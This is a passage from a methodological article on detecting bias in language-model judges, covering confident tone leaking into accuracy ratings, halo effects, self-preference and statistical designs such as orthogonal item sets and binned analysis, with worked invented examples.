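| Assertive | −22.3 | −16.9 | −9.3 |
| Simple | −19.8 | −12.9 | −1.3 |
| Complex | −14.3 | −7.8 | −12.1 |

Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors in every condition, and their shortfall was about four times as large for assertive answers as for cautious ones. The experts found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline ones, while the crowdworkers reported more. If crowdworkers simply missed a fixed share of errors, that could explain a larger shortfall where there are more errors to miss, but not this reversal.

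The results for complexity show that perceived assertiveness can't be the whole explanation. Crowdworkers rated the complex answers 3.77 out of 5 for assertiveness, slightly above the 3.73 for the assertive answers. Yet the gap between the crowdworkers' and experts' factual error rates was smaller than at baseline, because the experts found fewer errors in the complex answers while the crowdworkers' rate barely changed. Hosking and colleagues served as the experts themselves, and they acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

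A separate check in the same study found that relevance leaked into other ratings. Crowdworkers saw two answers from one model side by side, but one of the answers was to a different prompt. The misplaced answer should be irrelevant but no less accurate than usual, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. They still marked the misplaced answers as worse for factual errors and self-contradiction, though not for repetition. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other judgments. Some crowdworkers may also have checked the facts against the wrong article, which would mean they failed to distinguish between the criteria.

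The models in this study are old, but that matters less because the subjects were people. There is also reason to expect judges to share the bias, since developers train many models on human preferences and assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the crowdworkers' quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. A judge trained this way could have learned its preference for confident wording from people. If so, its agreement with them is not independent evidence that either is right.

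### Rating several criteria at once

When people rate several properties together, their rating of one can also leak into their rating of another. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) collected 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles. Crowdworkers rated them from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task covered a single criterion in one setting and all five in the other.

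The measure was the variance of a worker's ratings of one text across the criteria, the spread-within-a-row measure of halo applied to people. Rating everything at once reduced it by 37% for reviews (from 0.538 to 0.338) and by 28% for profiles (from 0.558 to 0.404), while average ratings hardly changed. Some of this reduction isn't halo, because workers also used extreme scores less often when they rated everything at once. But the variance of their ratings across texts fell by only 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, less than the variance across criteria.

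The two settings also differed in pay. Workers earned $0.05 for a task with five ratings and $0.02 for a task with one, so they earned half as much per rating in the joint setting, which may have encouraged less careful work. The settings also ran at different times, and many workers took part in both. Ito and Kashima treated the separate ratings as unbiased but acknowledged that this was only approximately true, because someone who rates only coherence can still base the rating on a general impression.

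They then tried to remove the bias statistically. Their basic model treats a rating as

rating = t + q + w + c + error

where t is the text's general quality, q is the difference between that and its quality on the criterion, w is the worker's leniency and c is the criterion's usual level. One extension replaces t + w with the worker's impression of the text, which varies randomly around t + w and influences that worker's ratings on every criterion. Another assumes that the size of the error is the same for all criteria when one worker rates one text.

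With six workers per review, the two extensions together raised the correlation between estimated and reference quality from 0.105 to 0.500 for coherence and from 0.158 to 0.519 for overall quality. With five workers, however, the correlation for writing style fell from 0.516 to 0.332. These models can correct for impressions that differ between workers, but if all the workers overrate a text because it sounds confident, the model will treat that shared impression as part of t, the text's real quality.

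In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that people evaluating answers from several language models also frequently conflated correctness, relevance, bias, groundedness and consistency. Their judgments followed the form and fluency of the answers, and over three rounds they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the rating instruments between rounds, so the increase can't be attributed to the tasks alone. The study is therefore better evidence that people confuse these criteria than of how much they confuse them.

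### Judges against trained essay raters

Crowdworkers are a weak standard, so it is fairer to ask whether judges show more halo than trained raters do. Sunkavalli pre-registered a test of this, fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. His measure was the residual correlation, which is the correlation between criteria after subtracting each essay's estimated overall quality. He hypothesized that it would be more than 0.10 higher for judges than for trained raters.

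The judges' residual correlations averaged 0.264 on the Brazilian ENEM essays. No comparable trained raters were available for those essays, so the human figure came from two sets of English student essays in the ASAP collection, each scored by two trained raters. The human raters' residual correlations averaged 0.148. The difference of 0.116 exceeded the 0.1 margin by only 0.016.

The two sets behind that average differed widely, with values between 0.00 and 0.07 on set 7 but 0.26 on set 8, about the same as the judges' average. ENEM and ASAP also differ in language and rubric. If the five ENEM competencies have more in common with one another than the ASAP traits do, subtracting overall quality could leave a higher correlation among them even if judges and people were equally prone to halo. The pre-registration also didn't specify whether the judges' average or each individual judge had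 to clear the margin, and only five of the twelve judges cleared it.

Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the trained raters and fitted one model to all the scores for each set. The result reversed:

| Essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

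On both sets, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. On set 7, no judge exceeded even the less halo-prone rater. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B fell between the two raters.

The trained raters' higher values in the joint model don't establish that trained people show more halo than judges. The same raters' values were only 0.00 to 0.26 in a calibration (a fit of the model) that used human scores alone. In the joint model, the judges outnumber them 11 to 2, so the estimate of an essay's quality is probably close to the judges' ratings. When a trained rater thinks an essay is better than that estimate, all of that rater's residuals rise together.

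An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people and judges each have a consistent view of an essay's quality. Each view has a variance of 1, and the two correlate at 0.7. A person's rating of each trait is the human view plus an independent deviation with a variance of 0.6. Subtracting the human view leaves only the deviations, so the residual correlation between traits is 0. Subtracting the judges' view also leaves the difference between the two views, which is the same for every trait and has a variance of 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. The residual correlation is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.5. The person's ratings are the same in both cases, and the calculation doesn't show whether the 0.5 reflects halo or a real quality that the judges missed.

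Halo values from different calibrations are therefore not comparable, and the reversal may partly reflect the judges' majority. Sunkavalli treats the comparison on the same essays as the better estimate but regards the question as unresolved until someone repeats it with a pre-registered design. He also admits that he ran the check in response to an independent review, after learning that the first comparison had gone against the judges, and that he might not have run it if the first comparison had simply failed. The safest conclusion for anyone choosing a reference is that human ratings may contain halo even when the raters are trained.

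### Can surface form alone predict the labels?

A simple program may reproduce a set of labels without understanding the texts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that, across four public sets of answer pairs, a predictor that used only surface form picked the answer labelled as better 55% to 67% of the time, the range mentioned earlier. Guessing would give 50%.

| Label set | Where the labels come from | Pairs | Predicted correctly |
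|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was constructed | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was constructed | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was constructed | 3,981 | 54.7% |

The paper's fifth set, HelpSteer2, has human ratings of single answers. The predictor did little better than chance on it, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.068. Only MT-Bench and HelpSteer2 provide direct evidence about human raters, and they support different conclusions.

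To stop judges from scoring well by favouring length, RewardBench kept the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones. This control failed because judges can now be correct in 59.7% of pairs by always choosing the shorter answer. RM-Bench systematically varies the style of both answers, which may be why its labels are the hardest to predict.

The 67.4% for MT-Bench could arise even if the voters were unbiased, because better answers may really be longer or better formatted. The paper doesn't settle how much the votes reflect a preference about length. Either way, agreement near that level is weak evidence that a judge assesses the content.

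The test is cheap to run on one's own labels:

1. Give the predictor the same input as the judge. If the judge compares two answers, the predictor should get both, in random order.
2. Prepare three versions of the predictor. One uses only the number of words. Another uses ten simple measures, such as punctuation, digits, capital letters, average word length and the frequency of hedges like "may" and "possibly". The last uses sequences of three to five characters.
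3. Fit a logistic regression for each version on four-fifths of the items and predict the labels of the rest, rotating until every item has a prediction. Items from the same source document must stay together, or the predictor can recognise the document and infer the label from it. Don't tune the settings.
4. Pool the predictions and calculate Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. For MT-Bench, this is (0.674 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.35.
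5. Shuffle the labels within each group of related items and repeat the procedure many times. The real result should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. If the shuffled labels are predictable too, there is a fault in the procedure.
6. Compare the best predictor with the judge and with the level of agreement that people reach, including the uncertainty in both.

Suppose the surface-form predictor agrees with 70% of the accuracy labels, the judge with 72% and a second human panel with 85%. The judge is only 2 points above the predictor, while the panel is 15 points above it. The judge might still be assessing content, so the next step is to check the answers the predictor got wrong. If the judge agrees with the labels on few of these, it is probably relying on similar cues.

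Comparing the three versions helps locate the problem. If word count alone predicts the accuracy labels, length is the likely cause. If only the character sequences predict them, the cause is harder to identify, because the sequences also capture some of the content. To test for confident tone, a researcher could fit a version that uses only the frequency of hedges and emphatic words. A high score would show that tone is associated with the accuracy labels, but an outside measure of accuracy would still be needed to tell whether tone is actually related to accuracy.

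### Better references

Objective measures avoid the problem where they exist. A program can count words, and researchers can score accuracy without human ratings by using questions with known answers. They can also build answers from a checklist of claims, as Zhu did, so that they know the correct rating before the judge sees the answer. These answers tend to be simpler than the ones judges rate in practice, so the leakage may differ between the two.

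For longer texts, experts can check each claim against a source. This helps most if they have to record their evidence. The annotators for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* had to quote the exact words that went beyond the evidence, which lets others inspect any disagreement. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and properly motivated annotators and giving them precise instructions and several examples. None of this rules out leakage, but an expert who has looked up Australia's capital has less reason to be swayed by the wording.

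Tone can still leak into the accuracy ratings when separate panels rate accuracy and confidence, as suggested earlier, because the accuracy panel reads the same confident wording. Blinding that panel to tone can address this more directly. An editor could extract the factual claims from each answer and rewrite them in neutral language before the panel sees them, keeping any hedge that is part of a claim. A second person should check that the editor hasn't changed the claims.

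Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or which result the researcher expects. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the annotators saw pairs of sentences in random order, without knowing which one had been edited or how. Three people labelled all 478 pairs and agreed 85% of the time on average. They agreed much less on edits that added detail about something the sentence already named, because one annotator regarded the extra detail as a stronger claim and the other two mostly didn't. The researchers excluded those edits because the annotators couldn't agree on the correct answer.

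For some properties, the human impression is what the researcher wants to measure. Whether an answer sounds confident, reads smoothly or seems friendly depends only on how its intended readers react. If longer sentences make a text seem less friendly to them, a judge is right to rate it as less friendly. The main concerns are then whether the panel resembles those readers and whether rating other properties at the same time has changed the panel's impressions. Overall preference is more disputed. A researcher should keep the effect of confident wording when predicting which answer users will choose, but not when assessing which answer will serve them better.

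## Can the test items tell two properties apart?

Even a perfect reference for accuracy can't reveal leakage if accuracy and confidence always go together in the test items. Suppose accuracy (A) equals confidence (B) for every answer in a set. The leaky judge's formula, 0.6A + 0.3B, then gives the same ratings as 0.9A, which has no leakage, and 0.9B, which ignores accuracy. No statistic can distinguish these formulas, because they fit every rating equally well, and adding more answers of the same kind won't help. It therefore makes sense to check the items before analysing the judge's ratings.

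### Checking an item set

The check needs reference ratings of both properties, and they shouldn't come from the judge. The leaky judge's ratings of accuracy and confidence would correlate at 0.27 even if the true correlation in the set were 0.

The next step is to calculate the correlation between the two reference ratings, with a 95% confidence interval. The usual method is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back. For 100 answers and a correlation of 0.6, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. The interval matters most when these answers are a sample from a larger pool that will supply the test items. Random error in the ratings makes the two properties look less correlated than they are, so the correlation needs the same correction for unreliability as before.

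A scatter plot can reveal a dependence that the correlation misses. Suppose writers sound confident when they are very right or very wrong, and hesitant in between. If accuracy A follows a normal distribution and confidence B = (A² − 1)/√2, the two have a correlation of 0 although accuracy completely determines confidence, and a plot of B against A would clearly show a U shape. A judge that responds only to accuracy, but separates bad answers from mediocre ones more sharply than good answers from excellent ones, might give ratings of 0.7A − 0.1(A² − 1). This equals 0.7A − 0.14B, so a regression on A and B would give a leakage of −0.14 even though confidence has no effect on the ratings.

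Counting the answers in each combination of high and low shows how much evidence there is about answers that are high on one property and low on the other. The table gives the expected counts for 500 answers when both properties are normally distributed and each is split at its median.

| True correlation | Accurate, confident | Accurate, hesitant | Inaccurate, confident | Inaccurate, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
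| 0 | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 176 | 74 | 74 | 176 |
| 0.9 | 214 | 36 | 36 | 214 |

The R tutorial *stimulus selection* sorts 96 words into four cells using two ratings, and the resulting counts of 26, 22, 27 and 21 are close to even.

How much each property varies matters too. If confidence varies half as much in one set as in another, the standard error for the effect of one point of confidence doubles, as it would with a quarter as many answers. A set with hardly any wrong answers also can't show whether emphatic wording helps wrong answers more than right ones.

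The last part of the check covers other properties that might affect the rating, such as length, topic and difficulty. Suppose length is unrelated to accuracy but correlates at 0.5 with confident tone, and each standard deviation of length adds 0.3 to the judge's accuracy rating. A regression that omits length will show a leakage of 0.15 from tone when there is none. Topic can also produce false leakage if the confident answers are mostly about history and the hesitant ones about medicine. For difficulty, a researcher can record how many people or models answer each question correctly and compare the averages across the four cells.

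### What correlation costs

When two properties correlate at r, the variance of the leakage estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is called the variance inflation factor.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Answers needed to match 500 uncorrelated ones (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 550 |
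| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 780 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 2,630 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 3.20 | 5,130 |

A correlation of 0.6 is therefore tolerable, but 0.9 usually isn't. Suppose another judge has a leakage of 0.1 and the same amount of random error as the leaky judge. With 500 answers and a perfect reference, the leakage estimate would be nearly four standard errors from zero if the two properties were uncorrelated, but less than two if their correlation were 0.9.

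With several predictors, r² becomes the share of the variance in confidence that the other predictors explain together. If accuracy and length each correlate at 0.6 with confidence but not with each other, they explain 72% of its variance. The factor is then 3.6, even though neither correlation looks alarming on its own.

More answers can compensate for a larger variance, but they can't remove the false leakage that an unreliable reference causes. With a reliability of 0.7 for the human accuracy rating, the clean judge's false leakage was 0.19 when the properties correlated at 0.6. It would be 0.49 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0 in an orthogonal set.

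An orthogonal set also makes the difference between the two invented judges visible without a regression:

| | Accuracy and confidence correlate at 0.6 | Orthogonal set |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky judge, correlation with accuracy | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Clean judge, correlation with accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Leaky judge, correlation with confidence | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Clean judge, correlation with confidence | 0.47 | 0 |

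In the orthogonal set, the leaky judge no longer gains 0.18 from tone. Its ratings now have a variance of 0.78, with 0.36 from accuracy, 0.09 from tone and 0.33 from random error. Their standard deviation is 0.885, so their correlation with accuracy is 0.6/0.885, or 0.68. The clean judge never used tone, so its correlation stays the same.

### Building an orthogonal set

The simplest method is to sample by cell. From the 500 answers, in which the two properties correlate at 0.6, a researcher could keep the 74 in each of the two mixed cells and draw 74 at random from each of the others. The counts are then equal, but the correlation is still about 0.41, because most answers in the mixed cells lie close to the medians while the other two cells contain the extremes. Dividing each property into more bands reduces the correlation further but leaves fewer usable answers. Either way, the researcher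 should recalculate the correlation after sampling.

New raters should also score the chosen answers. If the accuracy ratings used for selection had a reliability of 0.7, some answers are in the "inaccurate, confident" cell only because a rater scored their accuracy too low. Even if the set was chosen so that those ratings were uncorrelated with confidence, true accuracy would still rise by 0.24 standard deviations for each standard deviation of confidence.

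Matching keeps other properties equal across the cells. Guasch, Haro and Boada (2017), in *Clustering words to match conditions*, set out a method for experiments on words, which works equally well for answers:

1. Label each item with its cell. Two properties with two levels each give four cells.
2. Standardise the properties to be matched, such as length and difficulty, so that those with large numbers don't dominate.
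3. Run k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups items with similar values. More clusters give closer matches but leave more clusters without an item from every cell.
4. Discard those incomplete clusters, and keep an equal number of items per cell from each of the others.
5. Check that the cells don't differ on the matched properties. If they do, change the rule for dropping surplus items or the number of clusters.

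In their worked example, they start with 200 words and look for three groups of 30 that differ in frequency but match on six other variables. They accept a set if the groups show no statistically significant difference on any of those six, which is too lenient a test for small groups. With two groups of 30, a difference of half a standard deviation would pass. Reporting the size of each difference is better.

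Software can do the matching. MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, describes a case study in which the program Match found better-matched words than those chosen by hand for a published experiment. *LexOPS*, an R package for generating controlled sets of words, handles designs such as two levels of frequency combined with three of emotional tone. For a language model judge, matching on the question is often most useful. Four answers to the same question, one per cell, have the same topic and difficulty, which leaves mainly length to control.

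If the pool has too few answers of a rare kind, a person or a model has to write more. The common kinds should then come from the same source. Otherwise every "accurate, hesitant" and "inaccurate, confident" answer is artificial and the rest are natural, so any effect of artificial text on the ratings will look like an interaction between accuracy and confidence. Editing a single answer to change only its tone is a related but separate test with its own problems.

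### New confounds from selection and matching

An orthogonal set is unrepresentative by design. A hesitant answer that gets every fact right may read oddly, and a judge could mark it down for that. The set also understates how well the leaky judge would do on ordinary answers, where its correlation with the truth would be 0.78 rather than 0.68. Measuring both how much a judge leaks and how well it will perform in use therefore requires an orthogonal set and a set of ordinary answers.

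Psycholinguists ran into the limits of matching decades ago. Cutler (1981), in *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, asked whether it would be possible to run any psycholinguistic experiments at all by 1990. She gave the example of word frequency, where researchers had to match words on both the frequency of the exact form and the combined frequency of all its inflected forms. Guasch and colleagues quote her complaint about the "continual discovery of new confounds" and add that the list of frequency-related variables has grown dramatically since. Matching answers on word count similarly leaves sentence length, formatting and vocabulary free to differ. It can also create differences, because hedges take up words, so a hesitant 50-word answer may contain fewer facts than an emphatic one of the same length.

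Choosing items by hand can also introduce bias. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* cites Forster's finding that researchers who look through test words can accurately predict how quickly people will respond to them. Someone who knows how a judge tends to behave could likewise unintentionally pick answers that favour the expected result. The paper recommends automatic randomisation.

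Even properly matched sets can give unstable results. Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019), in *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, had 94 people identify spoken words against background noise and analysed the results for 1,081 words. By looking at these results while choosing words, they could build matched sets showing a strong positive effect of a property and others showing a strong negative effect of the same property.

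They then drew 5,000 pairs of 50-word sets at random, without using the results. The two sets in each pair differed in one property and matched on others.

| Property of the word | Effect in all 1,081 words | Matched pairs with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yes (p < 0.001) | 72.6% |
| Number of similar-sounding words | Yes (p < 0.001) | 53.8% |
| Clustering coefficient (how similar those words are to one another) | No (p > 0.5) | 2.1% |

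Earlier studies with matched sets had reported that a high clustering coefficient made words harder to recognise. Of the 105 significant results here, 41 showed this effect and 64 showed the opposite.

Much of the unreliability came from the analysis rather than the matching. Comparing the averages of a high group and a low group missed real effects two to three times as often as a regression on the same words. The regression did slightly better on matched words than on words drawn at random. For leakage tests, this supports building a balanced set but analysing the original ratings instead of the labels "high" and "low". The researcher should also finalise the items before seeing the judge's ratings.

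### Self-preference and difficult questions

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, so the contaminating property is authorship. Researchers have measured self-preference by having a judge compare its own answer with another model's and recording how likely it is to vote for its own when the other is better. They counted any such vote as bias.

But a judge's own wrong answers come only from questions it failed, and a judge that can't answer a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. If it guessed at random, it would choose its own wrong answer half the time without any preference for itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added the missing comparison. For each question the judge had failed, they replaced its answer with a wrong answer from another model, kept the competing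 answer the same and had the judge vote again. Self-preference is then

Δ = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

They applied this to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51% of the initial findings stayed significant. On average, the new baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured before. For four judges, the table gives the original measure in per cent and the corrected one in percentage points.

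| Judge and dataset | Judge's wrong answers | Original measure | After correction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 2,341 | 33.5 | −7.6 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 29 | 49.7 | 9.4 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 20 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 58 | 65.4 | 23.3 | < 0.0001 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. But a finding that lost its significance may still be true. Qwen2.5 7B's gap of 9.4 points, based on only 29 wrong answers, narrowly missed the significance threshold. The average reduction also hides large differences between judges, because a negative corrected value counts as a reduction of more than 100%. On the mathematics questions, the average reduction was 98.76%, but Qwen2.5 72B's corrected figure was still over a third of the original. These judges are several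 generations old, so the correction is of more lasting interest than the amounts.

The matching is also imperfect because two wrong answers to one question can differ in how obviously wrong they are. When Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. The matching is less certain on open-ended tasks such as translation, because it relied on other language models to determine which answer was worse.

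Counting the wrong answers by author and by whether the judge had solved the question would have revealed this problem before any analysis. The count would have shown no wrong answers from other models on questions the judge failed. Without those answers, there was no way to separate the effect of authorship on the judge's votes from the effect of difficulty.

### A 32-point effect from two-word answers

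In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) reports an error of his own. He was testing whether judges could tell a factual answer from an invented one in Turkish and English. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, and DeepSeek generated the Turkish ones. One judge, GLM-5.2, chose the factual answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

The 32-point gap first appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500, and Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's limited training on languages other than Chinese and English. But when he had Gemini generate the Turkish items instead, GLM's accuracy was 100%, compared with 61% on a matching set of 200 DeepSeek items. He took this as evidence of an interaction between the model that wrote the items and the model that judged them.

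A setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also limited DeepSeek's answers to five tokens. When Ballı finally read the items, he found no properly formed invented answers. Of the answers, 81.0% were the start of a conversational opener such as "Of course", 12.2% were identical to the factual answer, and the rest were other fragments. He raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out openers. GLM scored 100% on the new items, so the gap had come entirely from the broken ones.

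Comparing lengths should have exposed the fault, since DeepSeek's Turkish answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı noticed this difference during his analysis, but he explained it away by supposing that very short answers were hardest for the weakest judge. Comparing the Turkish items with the English ones would have been less revealing, because the factual answers in the English benchmark also averaged only 2.2 words. The first check in the procedure above would certainly have caught the fault, because anyone asked for a reference rating would have seen at once that the faulty responses didn't answer the questions.

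Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from every condition before calculating anything. To have a probability C of seeing at least one faulty item when a share p of them is faulty, a reader needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

items. For 99% confidence, that is 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. He also suggests reporting the average length in each condition, the share of invented answers identical to the factual one, and the share that are fragments or begin with a conversational opener.

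The same fault distorted a real effect. Ballı also measured how often judges preferred an answer with a bullet point in front of it to the same answer without one. The preference depended on length: DeepSeek mostly rejected the bullet on short answers but favoured it on long ones. Nearly all the answers in the Turkish and English sets were very short, so their similar results, which had suggested that language made no difference to the preference, covered only one end of the length range.

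## What does sorting items into a grid of bins show?

Leakage can vary from item to item, much as DeepSeek's preference for a bullet point depended on the length of the answer. A judge might give extra marks for confident wording only when an answer is wrong. Binned factorial analysis tests for such patterns by sorting the items into a grid and comparing the judge's average rating across cells.

### Building and reading the grid

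1. Collect reference ratings of accuracy and confidence from a source other than the judge.
2. Choose the cut-offs for each property before looking at the judge's ratings. Three levels of each give nine cells.
3. Put every item in its cell and count the items in each.
4. Average the judge's accuracy ratings in each cell.
5. Within each level of accuracy, subtract the average for hesitant answers from the average for confident ones. The result is the tone gap at that level.
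6. Average the tone gaps to get the main effect of confidence, and compare them with one another to find the interaction.

The table shows invented results for three judges on a scale from 1 to 10. For now, we assume that all answers at one level of accuracy are equally accurate. The conditional judge leaks only when accuracy is low.

| Judge | Accuracy | Hesitant | Neutral | Confident | Tone gap |
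|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Low | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Clean | Medium | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Clean | High | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Leaky | Low | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Leaky | Medium | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Leaky | High | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Conditional | Low | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Conditional | Medium | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Conditional | High | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

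The main effect of confident tone is 1.2 points for both the leaky and the conditional judge. If every cell holds the same number of answers, a regression with a single coefficient for tone gives both judges 0.6 points per level. Their interactions differ, because the tone gap falls by 3.6 points between low and high accuracy for the conditional judge but doesn't change for the leaky one. The conditional judge is therefore safe to use on good answers, but it rates a confidently wrong answer almost as highly as a half-right one.

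The neutral column can show whether leakage is one-sided. A judge might give hesitant answers 3.8 and both neutral and confident answers 5.0, which would mean that it lowers ratings for hedging without raising them for emphasis. Advice to "avoid emphatic wording" would then have no effect. With five or six levels of confidence, the grid can also show a threshold, such as a rating that stays flat until the wording becomes extreme and then jumps. A single coefficient would spread that jump evenly over the whole range.

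The grid also shows which combinations of properties are missing from the data. If a set contains no accurate but hesitant answers, a regression will still predict a rating for them by extending the pattern from the other cells. The empty cell makes it obvious that there is no evidence for that prediction.

### Unequal cells, intervals and cut-offs

Cells rarely hold equal numbers of items when the two properties are correlated. Suppose the clean judge rates 450 answers, with 90 in each of the two corners where accuracy and confidence agree, 20 in each of the two corners where they disagree, 70 in the centre and 40 in each of the other four cells. The confident answers average 5.9 and the hesitant ones 4.1. This gap arises only because most of the confident answers are accurate, but it looks like severe leakage. Calculating the tone gap within each level of accuracy and then averaging the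 three gaps gives the correct answer of 0.

Cells that contain different items can also produce a false interaction. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of language models' decisions in hiring, lending and triage, found an apparent interaction between an applicant's race and the wording of the instructions. The effect arose because the cells contained different applications. On applications that the cells shared, the estimates were −0.01 and −0.02 rating points, with 95% intervals that included zero. A new run in which every application had the same quota of each group confirmed this explanation.

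Each cell average needs a confidence interval, usually the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. If ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin is 0.31 for a cell of 90 answers and 0.66 for a cell of 20. In the set of 450 answers, the main effect of confidence has a margin of 0.41, but the difference between the tone gaps at low and high accuracy has a margin of 1.03. A study large enough to detect leakage may therefore be far too small to show where it occurs. When several answers respond to the same question, their ratings aren't independent, so the researcher should calculate the intervals by resampling whole questions.

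A researcher can base the cut-offs on the data, such as by dividing the answers into equal thirds, or on the meaning of the scale, such as "wrong", "partly right" and "right". Equal thirds keep the cells reasonably full, but "high accuracy" then means something different in each set of answers. Equal thirds are also impossible when too many ratings are identical, as on SummEval, where 89% of the human consistency ratings are 5 out of 5. With either method, trying several cut-offs and reporting the most striking grid makes a false finding more likely.

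### False effects from coarse bins

Answers in the same accuracy bin still differ in accuracy. Suppose a researcher splits accuracy and confidence at their medians, and the true correlation between them is 0.6. In the accurate half, the confident answers average 0.91 standard deviations above the overall mean in accuracy, while the hesitant ones average only 0.54, so binning hasn't held accuracy fixed.

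The clean judge's rating is 0.78A plus random error, so it reflects this difference in accuracy. Its tone gap is 0.78 × 0.36, or 0.28, although tone has no effect on its ratings. The leaky judge's rating is 0.6A + 0.3B plus random error. Its gap is 0.65, of which 0.22 comes from accuracy and 0.43 from tone. Each judge's gap is the same in the inaccurate half. With 500 answers and a perfect reference, the clean judge's main effect of confidence would be about four standard errors from zero.

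Maxwell and Delaney (1993) showed in *Bivariate Median Splits and Spurious Statistical Significance* that splitting two correlated predictors at their medians can make nonexistent effects statistically significant. Many researchers had assumed, reasonably for a single predictor, that a median split only makes real effects harder to detect, so an effect that was still significant after the split must be genuine. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, reviewed the usual justifications for splitting and concluded that it is rarely defensible.

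Coarse bins can also create a false interaction. One judge from the last section responds only to accuracy, most sharply among bad answers, with ratings of 0.7A − 0.1(A² − 1). After median splits, its tone gap is 0.33 in the inaccurate half and 0.18 in the accurate half. A researcher would probably conclude, incorrectly, that tone sways the judge and that it does so more when the answer is inaccurate.

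Finer bins reduce the problem. The next table keeps the median split for confidence but divides accuracy into more bins of equal size, and gives the average tone gap across them.

| Number of accuracy bins | Clean judge | Leaky judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy held exactly fixed | 0 | 0.41 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the outermost bins, which have no outer limit. With ten bins, the confident answers in the top bin are still 0.19 standard deviations more accurate than the hesitant ones, while in the inner bins the difference is 0.02 or less. But finer bins leave fewer answers in each cell. Of 500 answers, the top tenth for accuracy would contain about 45 confident answers and 5 hesitant ones.

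Matching within bins is another remedy. The researcher pairs each hesitant answer with the confident answer closest to it in accuracy, discards pairs whose accuracy differs by more than a set amount, and averages the rating differences across the remaining pairs. If no pair differs by more than 0.1 standard deviations in accuracy, the clean judge's false effect can't exceed 0.078. However, matching leaves many answers unused.

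Regression on the original ratings avoids the cut-offs altogether:

J = b₀ + aA + bB + cAB + dA² + e

Here c measures the interaction, and the leakage at a given level of accuracy is b + cA. If b is 0.3 and c is −0.2, leakage is 0.5 for an answer one standard deviation below average in accuracy and 0.1 for an answer one standard deviation above. The A² term is needed because A and B are correlated, which makes the product AB correlated with A². Without the A² term, the judge with ratings of 0.7A − 0.1(A² − 1) would appear to have an interaction of −0.09.

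Regression can miss a threshold or a one-sided effect because it assumes a smooth formula. A sensible compromise is to estimate leakage with the regression and then average its prediction errors in each cell of the grid. If the formula fits, these averages should be close to zero. A cluster of large positive errors among the inaccurate, confident answers would suggest leakage that the formula doesn't describe.

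### Regression to the mean

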